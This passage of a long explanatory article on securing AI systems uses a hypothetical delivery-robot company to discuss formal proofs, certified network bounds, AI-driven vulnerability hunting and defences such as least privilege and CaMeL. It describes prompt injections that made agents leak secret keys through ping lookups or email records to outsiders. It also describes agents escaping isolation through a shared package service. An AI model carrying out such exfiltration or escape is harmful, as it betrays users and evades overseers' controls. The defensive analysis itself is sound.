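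Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, with some additional measures, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. An attacker can often still crash a program that CHERI protects, which violates availability. CHERI also needs an extra mechanism to prevent the reuse of memory that a program has given up, and developers have to recompile their software and sometimes adapt it. Arm released a prototype processor with CHERI, called Morello, in 2022, but the mainstream server chips and GPUs that run most AI models don't have it. Researchers have proved that Morello's instruction set, as Arm specified it, doesn't let a program gain access it wasn't given, but the proof doesn't cover the manufactured chip.

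### Can proof cover a whole AI system?

Sceptics of full proof often begin with a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program ever reads past the end of a list. Take any program P and build a new one that simulates P, without reading past the end of a list during the simulation, and then does so once the simulation finishes. The new program reads past the end of a list if and only if P eventually stops. We could therefore use the procedure to decide whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

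(Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could examine every state. But a single kilobyte can be in 2^8192 different states.)

The theorem applies to methods that have to work for all programs. The robot company needs a proof for only one program, and its engineers can write that program so that the proof is manageable. Klein and colleagues did this by allowing interruptions of their kernel only at a few chosen points. Rust's compiler also avoids the difficulty by rejecting some safe programs because it can't show that they are safe. The theorem does give reason to doubt that a tool could certify the existing software around a language model as it stands.

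Sceptics also point out, correctly, that a proof covers a model of the machine and never the machine itself. The seL4 project acknowledges that its proofs' predictions don't apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. Engineers can still reduce what they assume. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, and later work checked the compiled code directly. Other assumptions have been harder to remove. Processors keep recent address translations in a small store, and *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation*, a doctoral thesis, notes that the proofs of all the major verified kernels assumed that the software managed this store correctly. If the store were modelled in detail, even reading memory would change the state of the program, which would complicate every step of the proof.

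Even a proof with many assumptions helps defenders, because it reduces what they have to check. An engineer can focus on 340 lines of assembly code and a list of hardware conditions instead of the whole system. Attackers can read the same list. *GPUThor* broke an assumption about memory that most programmers don't know they are making.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can write down exactly what a learned system should do. If engineers could define "person" in terms of pixel values, they wouldn't need to train a robot's network to recognise people. Nor can they specify exactly what it means for a language model to be helpful and never deceive anyone. A proof shows that a system meets a specification, so without a full specification engineers can't prove that the system always behaves correctly.

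Limited properties can still be proved. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This guarantees far less than safe flight, but it is precise, and a network that violated it would be dangerous. Such rules were easy to write because the inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and angle. They are harder to write for camera images.

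### Certified bounds for neural networks

For networks that classify images, researchers usually try to prove that no change to the image smaller than a stated size alters the network's answer. One method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron calculates 2x − y, both inputs are 1, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.1. Then 2x lies between 1.8 and 2.2, y lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the result lies between 0.7 and 1.3. If any positive result means "person", no change within the attacker's limit can remove that label.

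The ranges always contain the true values, but they are often too wide. If one layer copies x twice and the next subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess grows from layer to layer until the method cannot certify even a stable network. Exact methods avoid the excess by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each neuron is on or off, but forty neurons that could be either on or off could produce a trillion cases.

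The networks used to test verification tools have grown considerably. Those that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 neurons each. By 2022, the annual competition for verification tools included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, though only for very restricted changes to the picture.

A statistical method goes further. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get this answer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then for p above one half the answer can't change within a distance of

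R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined a classifier with a network that removes the noise, using about 850 million weights in total. On ImageNet, they certified 71% of answers as correct for every change up to a distance of 0.5.

That distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, is small. If the change is spread evenly over a picture of 150,528 numbers, each number can move by only a third of a step on the usual 255-step scale, whereas the attacks on robust networks described earlier could move each by four steps. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong because it rests on a sample. If the robot's network needs 10 milliseconds for a picture, 10,000 noisy copies would take 100 seconds, which is too slow to respond to a moving pedestrian.

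A proof that a neural network is stable may also fail to hold on the computer that runs it. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to change the answer of a network that a tool had "proved" stable, because the tool assumed exact arithmetic.

The leading language models have far more than 850 million weights, but the main problem is defining what to prove. The robot company wants a proof that its model never obeys instructions in a customer's delivery note. No measure of distance between texts can define that property, because a hostile note may look nothing like a harmless one or differ from it by a single word.

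### The dispute over provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, because even those systems cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, and accept the program only if a small, simple checker verified the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that AI could extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which engineers could then verify.

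*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a more detailed plan with three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a limit on the chance of harm, and the world model may be cautious instead of exact. The paper treats all three parts as matters of degree, so a weaker model or a less complete proof would still have some value.

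Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, while the dangers people care about are in the physical world. A proof that an AI will not cause harm needs a model of everything the harm depends on. For threats such as a dangerous organism, that would include human biology, which nobody can model or measure precisely enough. He also doubted that AI would soon remove these difficulties. He noted that a guarantee about a physical device requires somebody to inspect it and keep checking that nobody has altered it.

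Dickson seems right about broad promises of safety. A verified controller in the robot might guarantee that the motors get a stop command within 0.2 seconds whenever the range sensor reports an obstacle closer than one metre. Whether this protects a pedestrian depends on the sensor detecting them and the pavement not being icy, and the proof covers neither. Dalrymple and colleagues would add ice to the world model, but Dickson would object that the model might still omit other hazards.

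But Tegmark and Omohundro's point is strong when applied to resilience to attack, which is a narrower requirement than safety in general. A proof that no message can make the controller ignore the sensor doesn't weaken as attackers become more skilled, because it assumes nothing about their skill. It can fail only if one of its assumptions is false. Several of those assumptions concern hardware, which attackers have become better at exploiting, so the advantage of a proof is greatest for software on a machine that outsiders can't touch or share.

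### How much cheaper proofs have become

At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, proving a 500-line emergency stop correct would take 250 person-days, which is a lot of work but feasible. Ten million lines of server software would take about 23,000 person-years, and probably more, because invariants interact. AI systems that write proofs could reduce this work. Kleppmann predicted that they would make formal verification common in industry, partly because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, adds that AI has also made verification more necessary, since it produces code far faster than anyone can review it and nearly half of that code fails basic security tests.

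The reported time savings are large. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof assistant to another took about two person-days of human effort, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising a 166-page mathematical paper from OpenAI would have taken people 132,800 hours, while OpenAI needed 17. In a presentation that Lean (2026) published, Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, says his team is "verifying code faster than we can write it".

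These figures don't measure the effort needed to verify ordinary software. Theorem Labs started from a textbook that already existed in formal language, and the company estimated the saving itself. Cook's comparison is about mathematics. It compares hours of human work with hours of elapsed time, and includes a guess that research is 20 times harder to formalise than a textbook. Cryptographic code is unusually well suited to verification because its specifications are already mathematical.

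Work on larger programs is less encouraging. *PROMISE* (April 2026) concluded that such methods "remain far from scaling to large verification developments", even though language models could prove some of the lemmas in big projects. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) pointed out that the usual tests for AI provers leave out programs that do several things at once or share memory that can change. Inference engines do both. AI provers improved quickly over the same months, so these judgments may become outdated.

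If the 350-fold saving that Theorem Labs claims applied to the ten million lines of server software, the proof would need about 65 person-years, which a large company could afford. Somebody would still have to write the specifications and check that they match what people need, and a weak specification is easier to overlook when proofs take little effort. Clawdbytes (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, with little human help, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. This impressive theorem may be the most important one for a backup program, but it applies only to files that the library's own compressor produced, and an attacker would write the file by hand.

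## Finding and fixing flaws one by one

Proofs cover small components, so the robot company has to secure most of its software by an older method, in which people search for flaws, developers fix them, and operators install the fixes. In principle this could go on until no flaw remains, and the system would then satisfy the strict reading without a proof. Whether that can happen depends on how many flaws there are, what share people find, and how many new ones developers add in the meantime.

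### Sparse or dense

In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Dan Geer (2015), another security specialist, explained why the answer matters. Fixing one flaw makes a real difference if a program has six, but no detectable difference if it has 6,000, because an attacker who loses that flaw simply uses another.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes both men's answers. Geer thinks flaws are scarce enough that a rich buyer could corner the world market in them. Schneier thinks they are plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the easy ones greatly improves security. The two views are partly compatible, since an attacker with a small budget may run out of easy flaws while thousands of difficult ones remain. The paper concludes that any modern software in use always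 has more undiscovered flaws.

The security blog Errata Security (2016) proposed a third answer, that flaws are sparse but there is far too much code to search all of it thoroughly. Researchers can search one important program, such as the Chrome browser, until flaws in it become rare, but the robot company runs hundreds of packages, and most of them have never had that kind of attention.

Geer (2019) makes a rough estimate from two figures, 40 programming errors per thousand lines of code and a security company's 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. Together they imply that one error in 400 is a vulnerability. Ten million lines would then contain 400,000 errors and 1,000 vulnerabilities. He admits that the cautious assumption is that every error is a vulnerability until somebody shows otherwise.

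Geer also describes how biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by removing some each day and measuring how quickly the catch shrinks. Suppose a team finds 60 flaws in a program in the first month and, with the same effort, 30 in the second. If it finds the same share of the remaining flaws each month, that share must be half, so the program started with 120. The method works only if no new flaws are added and the share found stays constant, but developers keep adding flaws and searchers' tools keep improving.

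(For the robot's trained model, the dense answer is plainly right, because retraining on some misleading pictures leaves countless others.)

### Measurements from before AI searchers

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla examined records of reported flaws and couldn't rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for many years, as they would if the supply were practically endless. He saw no good evidence that searching for flaws had made software better.

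In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) got a more encouraging result from OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. They followed it through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. At the end, 61% of its lines were older than the first version studied, and 62% of the reported flaws were already present in that first version. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports had fallen. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both programs became safer with age, but newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code had been when it was new.

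But a falling rate of reports could mean either that the flaws are running out or just those that current methods can find. The Firefox study ended in 2020, and what happened to Firefox in 2026 suggests the second.

Reports also leave out flaws that people find and keep to themselves. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, drew on rare access to a collection of such flaws. According to Federal Times, the collection held more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public. A working exploit took a median of 22 days to write and then lasted 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. The Intercept (2017) reports that severe flaws didn't get fixed any sooner than minor ones.

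Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that after a year, outsiders had found only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. If the same share holds for all the flaws in those programs, outsiders missed more than 16 flaws for each one they found.

The true supply was probably smaller. People who collect zero-days prefer flaws that nobody else is likely to notice, which makes the overlap unusually low. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry about rival intelligence agencies, which don't announce what they find. The collection was also small and may not have been typical. Brown, of the zero-day seller Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience the average is closer to one year and the maximum is three.

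### Why the count settles above zero

Suppose the robot company releases new software every quarter, and each release adds 20 flaws. Between releases its engineers find and fix half of all the flaws, old and new. If the program has 40 flaws after a release, they fix 20, and the next release brings the number back to 40. A program that starts with 1,000 flaws gets down to 44 within two years but then hardly improves.

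In general, let a be the number of flaws each release adds and f the share that the engineers fix before the next. If x flaws remain just before a release, there are x + a after it and (1 − f)(x + a) a quarter later. The count has settled when this equals x, which gives

x = a(1 − f)/f before each release and a/f after it.

If the engineers find 90% of flaws instead of half, the count settles at about 2 before each release and about 22 after it. Better searching can't bring the count after a release below 20, because each release adds 20 new flaws. The count reaches zero only if the company stops adding code, and security fixes also add code.

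Searching before the release is more effective. If a check catches 90% of the new flaws before customers get them, each release adds only two, and the average count swings between about 2.2 just after a release and 0.2 just before the next. The software would then often have no flaws just before a release, but the company wouldn't know when, so it could make little use of this.

The model's least realistic assumption is that every flaw is equally easy to find. In 2026 Mozilla fixed a flaw that had been in its Firefox browser for 20 years. If every flaw had a 50% chance of being found each quarter, the chance of one surviving those 80 quarters would be about 1 in 10^24. So some flaws are far harder to find than others, and the hard ones accumulate until somebody searches in a new way.

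### What AI systems have found

DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded a two-year contest in August 2025 (*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). The finalists' programs searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws, and had to write fixes without human help. In July 2025 Google said that its similar system, Big Sleep, had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers already knew about and were about to use.

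In early 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for flaws for two weeks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues report 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026). Mozilla then built its own system, in which a model must support each suspected flaw with a test case that makes the browser misbehave, and ran it with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects. In November 2026, OpenAI published results for its GPT-6 Cyber model on Firefox and the Linux kernel, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*.

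| Search | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's final, planted flaws | 54 of 70 | All | 43, by the AI systems |
| DARPA's final, flaws nobody had planted | 18 | All | 11, by the AI systems |
| Firefox with Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 271 | All, by Mozilla | All |
| Anthropic's open-source scan (to 2 November 2026) | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed | 629 of the 5,087 reported |
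| Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber | 1,724 | Working exploits for 948 | No total; OpenAI reported 304 with proposed fixes |

DARPA's final is the only search here with a known number of flaws to find, and the systems missed 23% of them. Nobody can calculate that share for Firefox or Linux. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the average cost of a successful task at only about $152. The systems were worse at fixing flaws than at finding them. CyberScoop reports that they fixed 11 of the 12 unplanted flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C.

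The Firefox result raised the standard for calling software well searched. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month throughout 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, including the 271 from Mythos Preview's first trial. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, but it doesn't write exploits to check whether an attacker could use a flaw, and it says a single high-severity flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser.

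### False reports and slow repairs

An invented flaw takes seconds to generate and may take an engineer hours to disprove. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 5% of that year's reports described a real vulnerability. His team stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026.

The better systems have a much lower false-alarm rate. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). That figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because the firms first review the findings that seem most serious. Severity is less certain. By the time of Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model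 had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Repairs have become the bottleneck. On 22 May 2026 the same dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones. By 2 November the totals were 5,087 and 629. In those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and fixed about three. Anthropic probably misses some fixes, and in November it lowered its totals after finding many duplicates, but neither correction would close the gap. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the lack of patches strange and objected that outsiders had to take the company's word for the data.

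Anthropic now partly answers him on the dashboard by publishing a hash for each finding, a short fingerprint computed from the full report. When it later releases the report, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has changed the text. Until then, the hashes don't show that the findings are real or new. The security company VulnCheck noticed several flaws that maintainers seem to have fixed before Anthropic reported them.

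Mozilla kept up because it has paid staff. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and by November security fixes took 27% of Firefox's engineering work, up from about 10% a year earlier, as 何 reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026). Volunteers who maintain a small library in their spare time can't do the same, and AI software depends on many such libraries.

### Can defenders use up the supply?

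Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that defenders will soon be able to find every defect in the Firefox browser. It says attackers used to have the advantage because the best flaws took a skilled person months to find. An attacker could spend those months on a single flaw, while a defender would have had to spend them on every part of the program. If a machine finds such flaws cheaply, the defender can search the whole program. Mozilla had also seen no flaw that an excellent human researcher couldn't have found, and it takes this as a sign that the browser has no flaws of a kind people couldn't find. It concludes that the number of defects is limited because people designed the browser in parts that people can understand.

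Any program has finitely many defects, so the claim depends on finding them all. Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws, and Mythos Preview then found 271 that the first search had missed. Mozilla ran several more generations of leading models over the code, and GPT-6 Cyber still found another 81. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them of high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). (Mozilla has changed how it counts, so this total isn't comparable with earlier releases.)

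The evidence so far fits a large stock of hard-to-find flaws about as well as it fits few remaining flaws. The fall from 271 to 81 might mean that the supply is running down, but the searchers, tools and effort all differed, which breaks the frog method's main condition. Some of the 81 may also be in code that developers added after April.

The optimists have a better argument about new code. A developer can search a change before anyone outside sees it, the only time the defender is certain to be first. Mozilla plans to scan changes as they enter its code. In the quarterly model, this lowers a, the number of flaws each release adds, and therefore both levels at which the count settles. The main threat to this plan, which Mozilla mentions, is that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand. Inference engines may be a harder case than browsers because they change so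 quickly, and GRIEF's eight-hour tests found many flaws in two of them.

Attackers can use the same models. GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 Linux exploits, each of which would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 with the same tools. OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to catch up.

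What protects users is the overlap between the flaws that defenders fix and those that attackers could find. Suppose an attacker is able to find ten of the flaws in a program, and defenders have fixed each with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the ten remains is

1 − f^10,

which is 65% if f is 90%, and still almost 10% if f is 99%. Removing nine-tenths of the flaws therefore leaves this attacker with better than even odds.

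The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently may be too pessimistic. If both sides run similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who starts first removes the ones the attacker would have used. The low overlap RAND found was among people working by hand. Two cases suggest that overlap is now more common, though they can't establish a rate: Google's SQLite case, and an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. More overlap makes prompt fixing more valuable. It also makes a known flaw more dangerous to leave unfixed, because the defender should expect others to find it soon.

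### From a published fix to an attack

By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. In RAND's data, outsiders found less than 1% of the collected flaws in the first 90 days, which suggests that the delay is safe. However, a fix can reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, see what the developers changed, and attack people who still run the old version.

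In autumn 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested how quickly an AI system can do this. It gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, the published changes to Firefox's code, including fixes that had not yet reached all users. The model built working attacks on six versions, and each attack combined several flaws. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026) reports that this took 12 to 48 hours and that individual trials cost about $1,000. The researchers chose the conditions. The attacks also relied on a flaw that nobody had fixed yet, so the published fixes alone were not enough.

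Mozilla responded by changing when it publishes fixes. An attacker has to break the part of Firefox that displays a page and then escape from the compartment around it. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla now wants to avoid publishing fixes for flaws in both parts at the same time, so that an attacker who works out one flaw gets fewer hints about the other. Mozilla also withholds some of its tests until users have the fix, because a test can show exactly how to trigger a flaw.

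Real attackers were getting faster before they had such models. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time from a fix to the first known attack at 63 days for 2018–19 and five days for 2023. Many users take much longer than that to update. The WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier. Some machines can't get fixes at all. Firefox 159 doesn't run on Windows 8.1 or older, and in March 2027 Mozilla will stop updating the last version that does.

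Faster updates are risky because a hurried fix can break a working system. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2026 that the flood of newly found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly. The problem is worse for the robot company. At 20 firmware updates a day, an attacker who needs two days to turn the published fix into an exploit can still use it against 460 of the 500 robots.

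## Withstanding an attack that gets through

The robot company will therefore spend part of most years running robots with a flaw that somebody already knows how to exploit. During those weeks, the damage depends on what access the flaw gives an attacker and how quickly the company can revoke it. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) similarly accepts that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls an operator applies, and it aims for AI systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures.

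### Keeping a break-in small

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. The robot's picture-decoding program has to read from the camera and pass pictures on, but it doesn't need access to the internet, the parcel lock or the motors. If the operating system enforces these limits, an attacker who takes over the decoder with a malformed picture can't unlock the compartment. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos calls it "excessive agency" when an AI system can act beyond its intended scope.

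The attacker can still feed false pictures to the pedestrian network, because the decoder has to be able to send it pictures. Least privilege removes only the permissions a program doesn't need, so an attacker who hijacks the program can still use the ones it does need.

Isolation separates programs so that they can affect each other only through channels the designers chose. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that developers should treat the model in an AI agent as an untrusted program and put the security checks outside it. The component that does the checking must resist tampering and examine every request.

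Examining every request is difficult. Claude Code, a programming agent, needed a person's approval to run many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it could run ping without asking. Ping tests whether another machine is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping a machine whose name contained them. Looking up the name sent the keys to the attacker.

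Shared services are another common gap. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in separate compartments with restricted network access, but they shared a service for downloading software packages. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. The robot company could make the same mistake with a logging server that every program writes to and some also read from.

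Isolation should also separate the robots from one another. If each robot has its own key for connecting to the cloud service, a thief who extracts the key from one robot can impersonate only that robot instead of all 500. Separate keys don't help against a flaw in the firmware, because all the robots run the same firmware.

### Limiting a deceived language model

The model that reads customers' delivery notes is harder to confine, because it receives the operator's instructions and strangers' text as one sequence, and nobody can make it reliably obey only the operator. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to limit the harm when the model is deceived, as it sometimes will be.

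Suppose an employee asks the company's agent to text a customer, at the number in her delivery note, that her parcel will arrive at four. One model, the planner, sees only this request. It writes a short program:

```
note = get_delivery_note(parcel)
number = ask_reader("Find the phone number", note)
send_text(number, "Your parcel will arrive at four.")
```

A separate interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the second line, it gives the note to another model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return an answer in the required form. The planner never receives the note. If the note contains an instruction to reveal the previous customer's address, it may mislead the reader, but the program has no step that looks up an address and the reader can't add one.

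Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023, but his version had a gap, as he acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A hostile note could still make the reader return the attacker's phone number, and the program would send the text there. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. A value calculated from others inherits their tags, so the phone number carries the note's tag. Before each action, the interpreter applies a policy. For example, the policy might allow texts only to numbers already in the customer database and require the interpreter to ask the employee about any others.

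Protection of this kind makes an agent somewhat less capable. The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, the figure in its first version. Debenedetti and colleagues later raised it to 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

Other researchers have measured larger losses. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

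The losses occur mainly because the planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If a delivery note reads "same number as last time", an ordinary agent looks up the previous note, while CaMeL can do so only if the program already provides for it.

CaMeL's security also has limits. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and employees who get too many requests for approval start approving everything. A hostile note can still make the reader return a false answer, so a summary may be wrong even when every action was permitted. The interpreter itself may contain errors. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found mistakes in how it passes on tags. They also point out that when a program fails, CaMeL starts a new attempt without tags, although the error message from the last attempt may depend on a stranger's text. (CaMeL censors these messages,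 but that gives no formal guarantee.)

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more basic problem, that agents protected by CaMeL can be insecure when they work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treats the coordinator's requests as trusted, so its planner read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan, even though no single agent had broken its own rules.

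The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. In 949 attack cases for each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, the success rate ranged from zero against GPT-5.5 to 36.1% against GPT-4.1. Nasr and colleagues showed that tests using a fixed list of attacks are weak evidence of security. Multi-CaMeL's structure is a better reason to trust it, because a planner can't follow instructions in text that never reaches it. The extra separation reduced success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

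Two other designs from 2026 extend CaMeL. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any of it runs. For example, the robot company could require that no program unlocks a compartment before the customer has confirmed their identity. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite diagram of its possible steps and searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, it sends the path to the planner to help it repair the program. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs because it treats every loop as able to repeat any number of times.

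*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner must cover so many situations that an average program contains 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and the agents keep at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones. An attacker can't add steps but can choose among those already there. If the program says to close any cookie notice, the agent will click on a fake one in an advertisement. The delivery robot has the same weakness even without a language model. If its planner takes the alley whenever the pavement is blocked, a thief can put a traffic cone on the pavement and wait in the alley.

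### Checking for changes

An intruder who stays inside one program may still try to alter the model or the start-up code. The company can detect this by checking each file's hash, which changes if any part of the file changes. In its code of practice, the UK government asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they supply, so that others can confirm they have the genuine ones. For start-up code, a small program built permanently into the chip checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program then checks the one after it, and so on up to the weights.

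These checks stop a thief who replaces the firmware or an intruder who swaps the weights on the disk, but they don't stop an attack made before the files were signed. If someone poisoned the training data, the poisoned model still matches the hash its developers published. LiteLLM's malicious versions would have passed a check against PyPI's record, since the attackers uploaded them with real credentials. Old software with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the chip needs a counter that lets it refuse any version older than the last one it ran.

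Start-up checks also can't detect later changes in memory. Error-correcting memory repairs most single bit flips, and the robot could recompute the hash of its weights every minute to find the rest. But a change would then go unnoticed for 30 seconds on average, enough time for a robot moving at two metres per second to cover 60 metres. The hash would also miss the change in *GPUBreach*, where the attackers altered the mathematics library, not the weights. A test picture with a known answer would probably expose that attack, which ruined nearly every classification, but not a backdoor that waits for a trigger.

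The program that checks the files has to be out of the attacker's reach. Otherwise the attacker could make it report the correct hash for an altered file, much as the false NVIDIA library reported that processors were idle.

### Noticing an intruder

Detection matters most for attacks that take time, such as mining or a slow search through connected machines. It is difficult because attacks are rare and harmless anomalies are common. Suppose a detector examines each of the 500 robots once an hour for 12 hours a day and never misses an attack, but gives a false alarm in 1% of examinations. That makes 6,000 examinations and 60 false alarms a day. If there is one real attack a year, only about one alarm in 22,000 is genuine, and the staff will have stopped checking alarms long before it comes. With one false alarm per 100,000 examinations, they would get about 22 a year and could investigate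 each one.

Even a good alarm may come too late for a person to act on. The attacker who moved from Marimo to a company's gateway needed eight seconds. An automatic response, such as disconnecting a server that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar address, is fast enough, but an attacker who learns what triggers it can disconnect servers at will. A detector of unusual behaviour is also unlikely to catch a dispatcher who misuses the cameras during a normal shift.

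### Falling back to something simpler

The robot needs another controller when its main computer can no longer be trusted. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha recommended having a complicated controller do the normal work while a simple, well-checked one monitors it and takes over when necessary. In the robot, the simple controller might read a range sensor and cut the motors when an obstacle is within a metre, regardless of the route planner's commands.

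Whether that protects anyone depends on speed. If the controller needs 0.2 seconds to react and the brakes slow the robot by four metres per second every second, a robot travelling at v metres per second stops within

0.2v + v²/8 metres.

At two metres per second, the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop and just avoids the obstacle. It needs about 1.7 metres at three metres per second, so it hits the obstacle. The simple controller must therefore limit the speed as well, or an attacker in the main computer can defeat the stop by driving the robot faster.

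This arrangement stops a hijacked route planner from driving the robot into a pedestrian in its path. It doesn't protect against someone who blinds the range sensor, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may be less than a metre away before the sensor detects them. Remote stop orders should require a signature, and the robots should make most decisions to stop by themselves, to keep attackers from halting the whole fleet. On a level crossing, the simple controller should move the robot off the tracks before stopping it, which makes the controller more complex.

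### Restoring a clean copy

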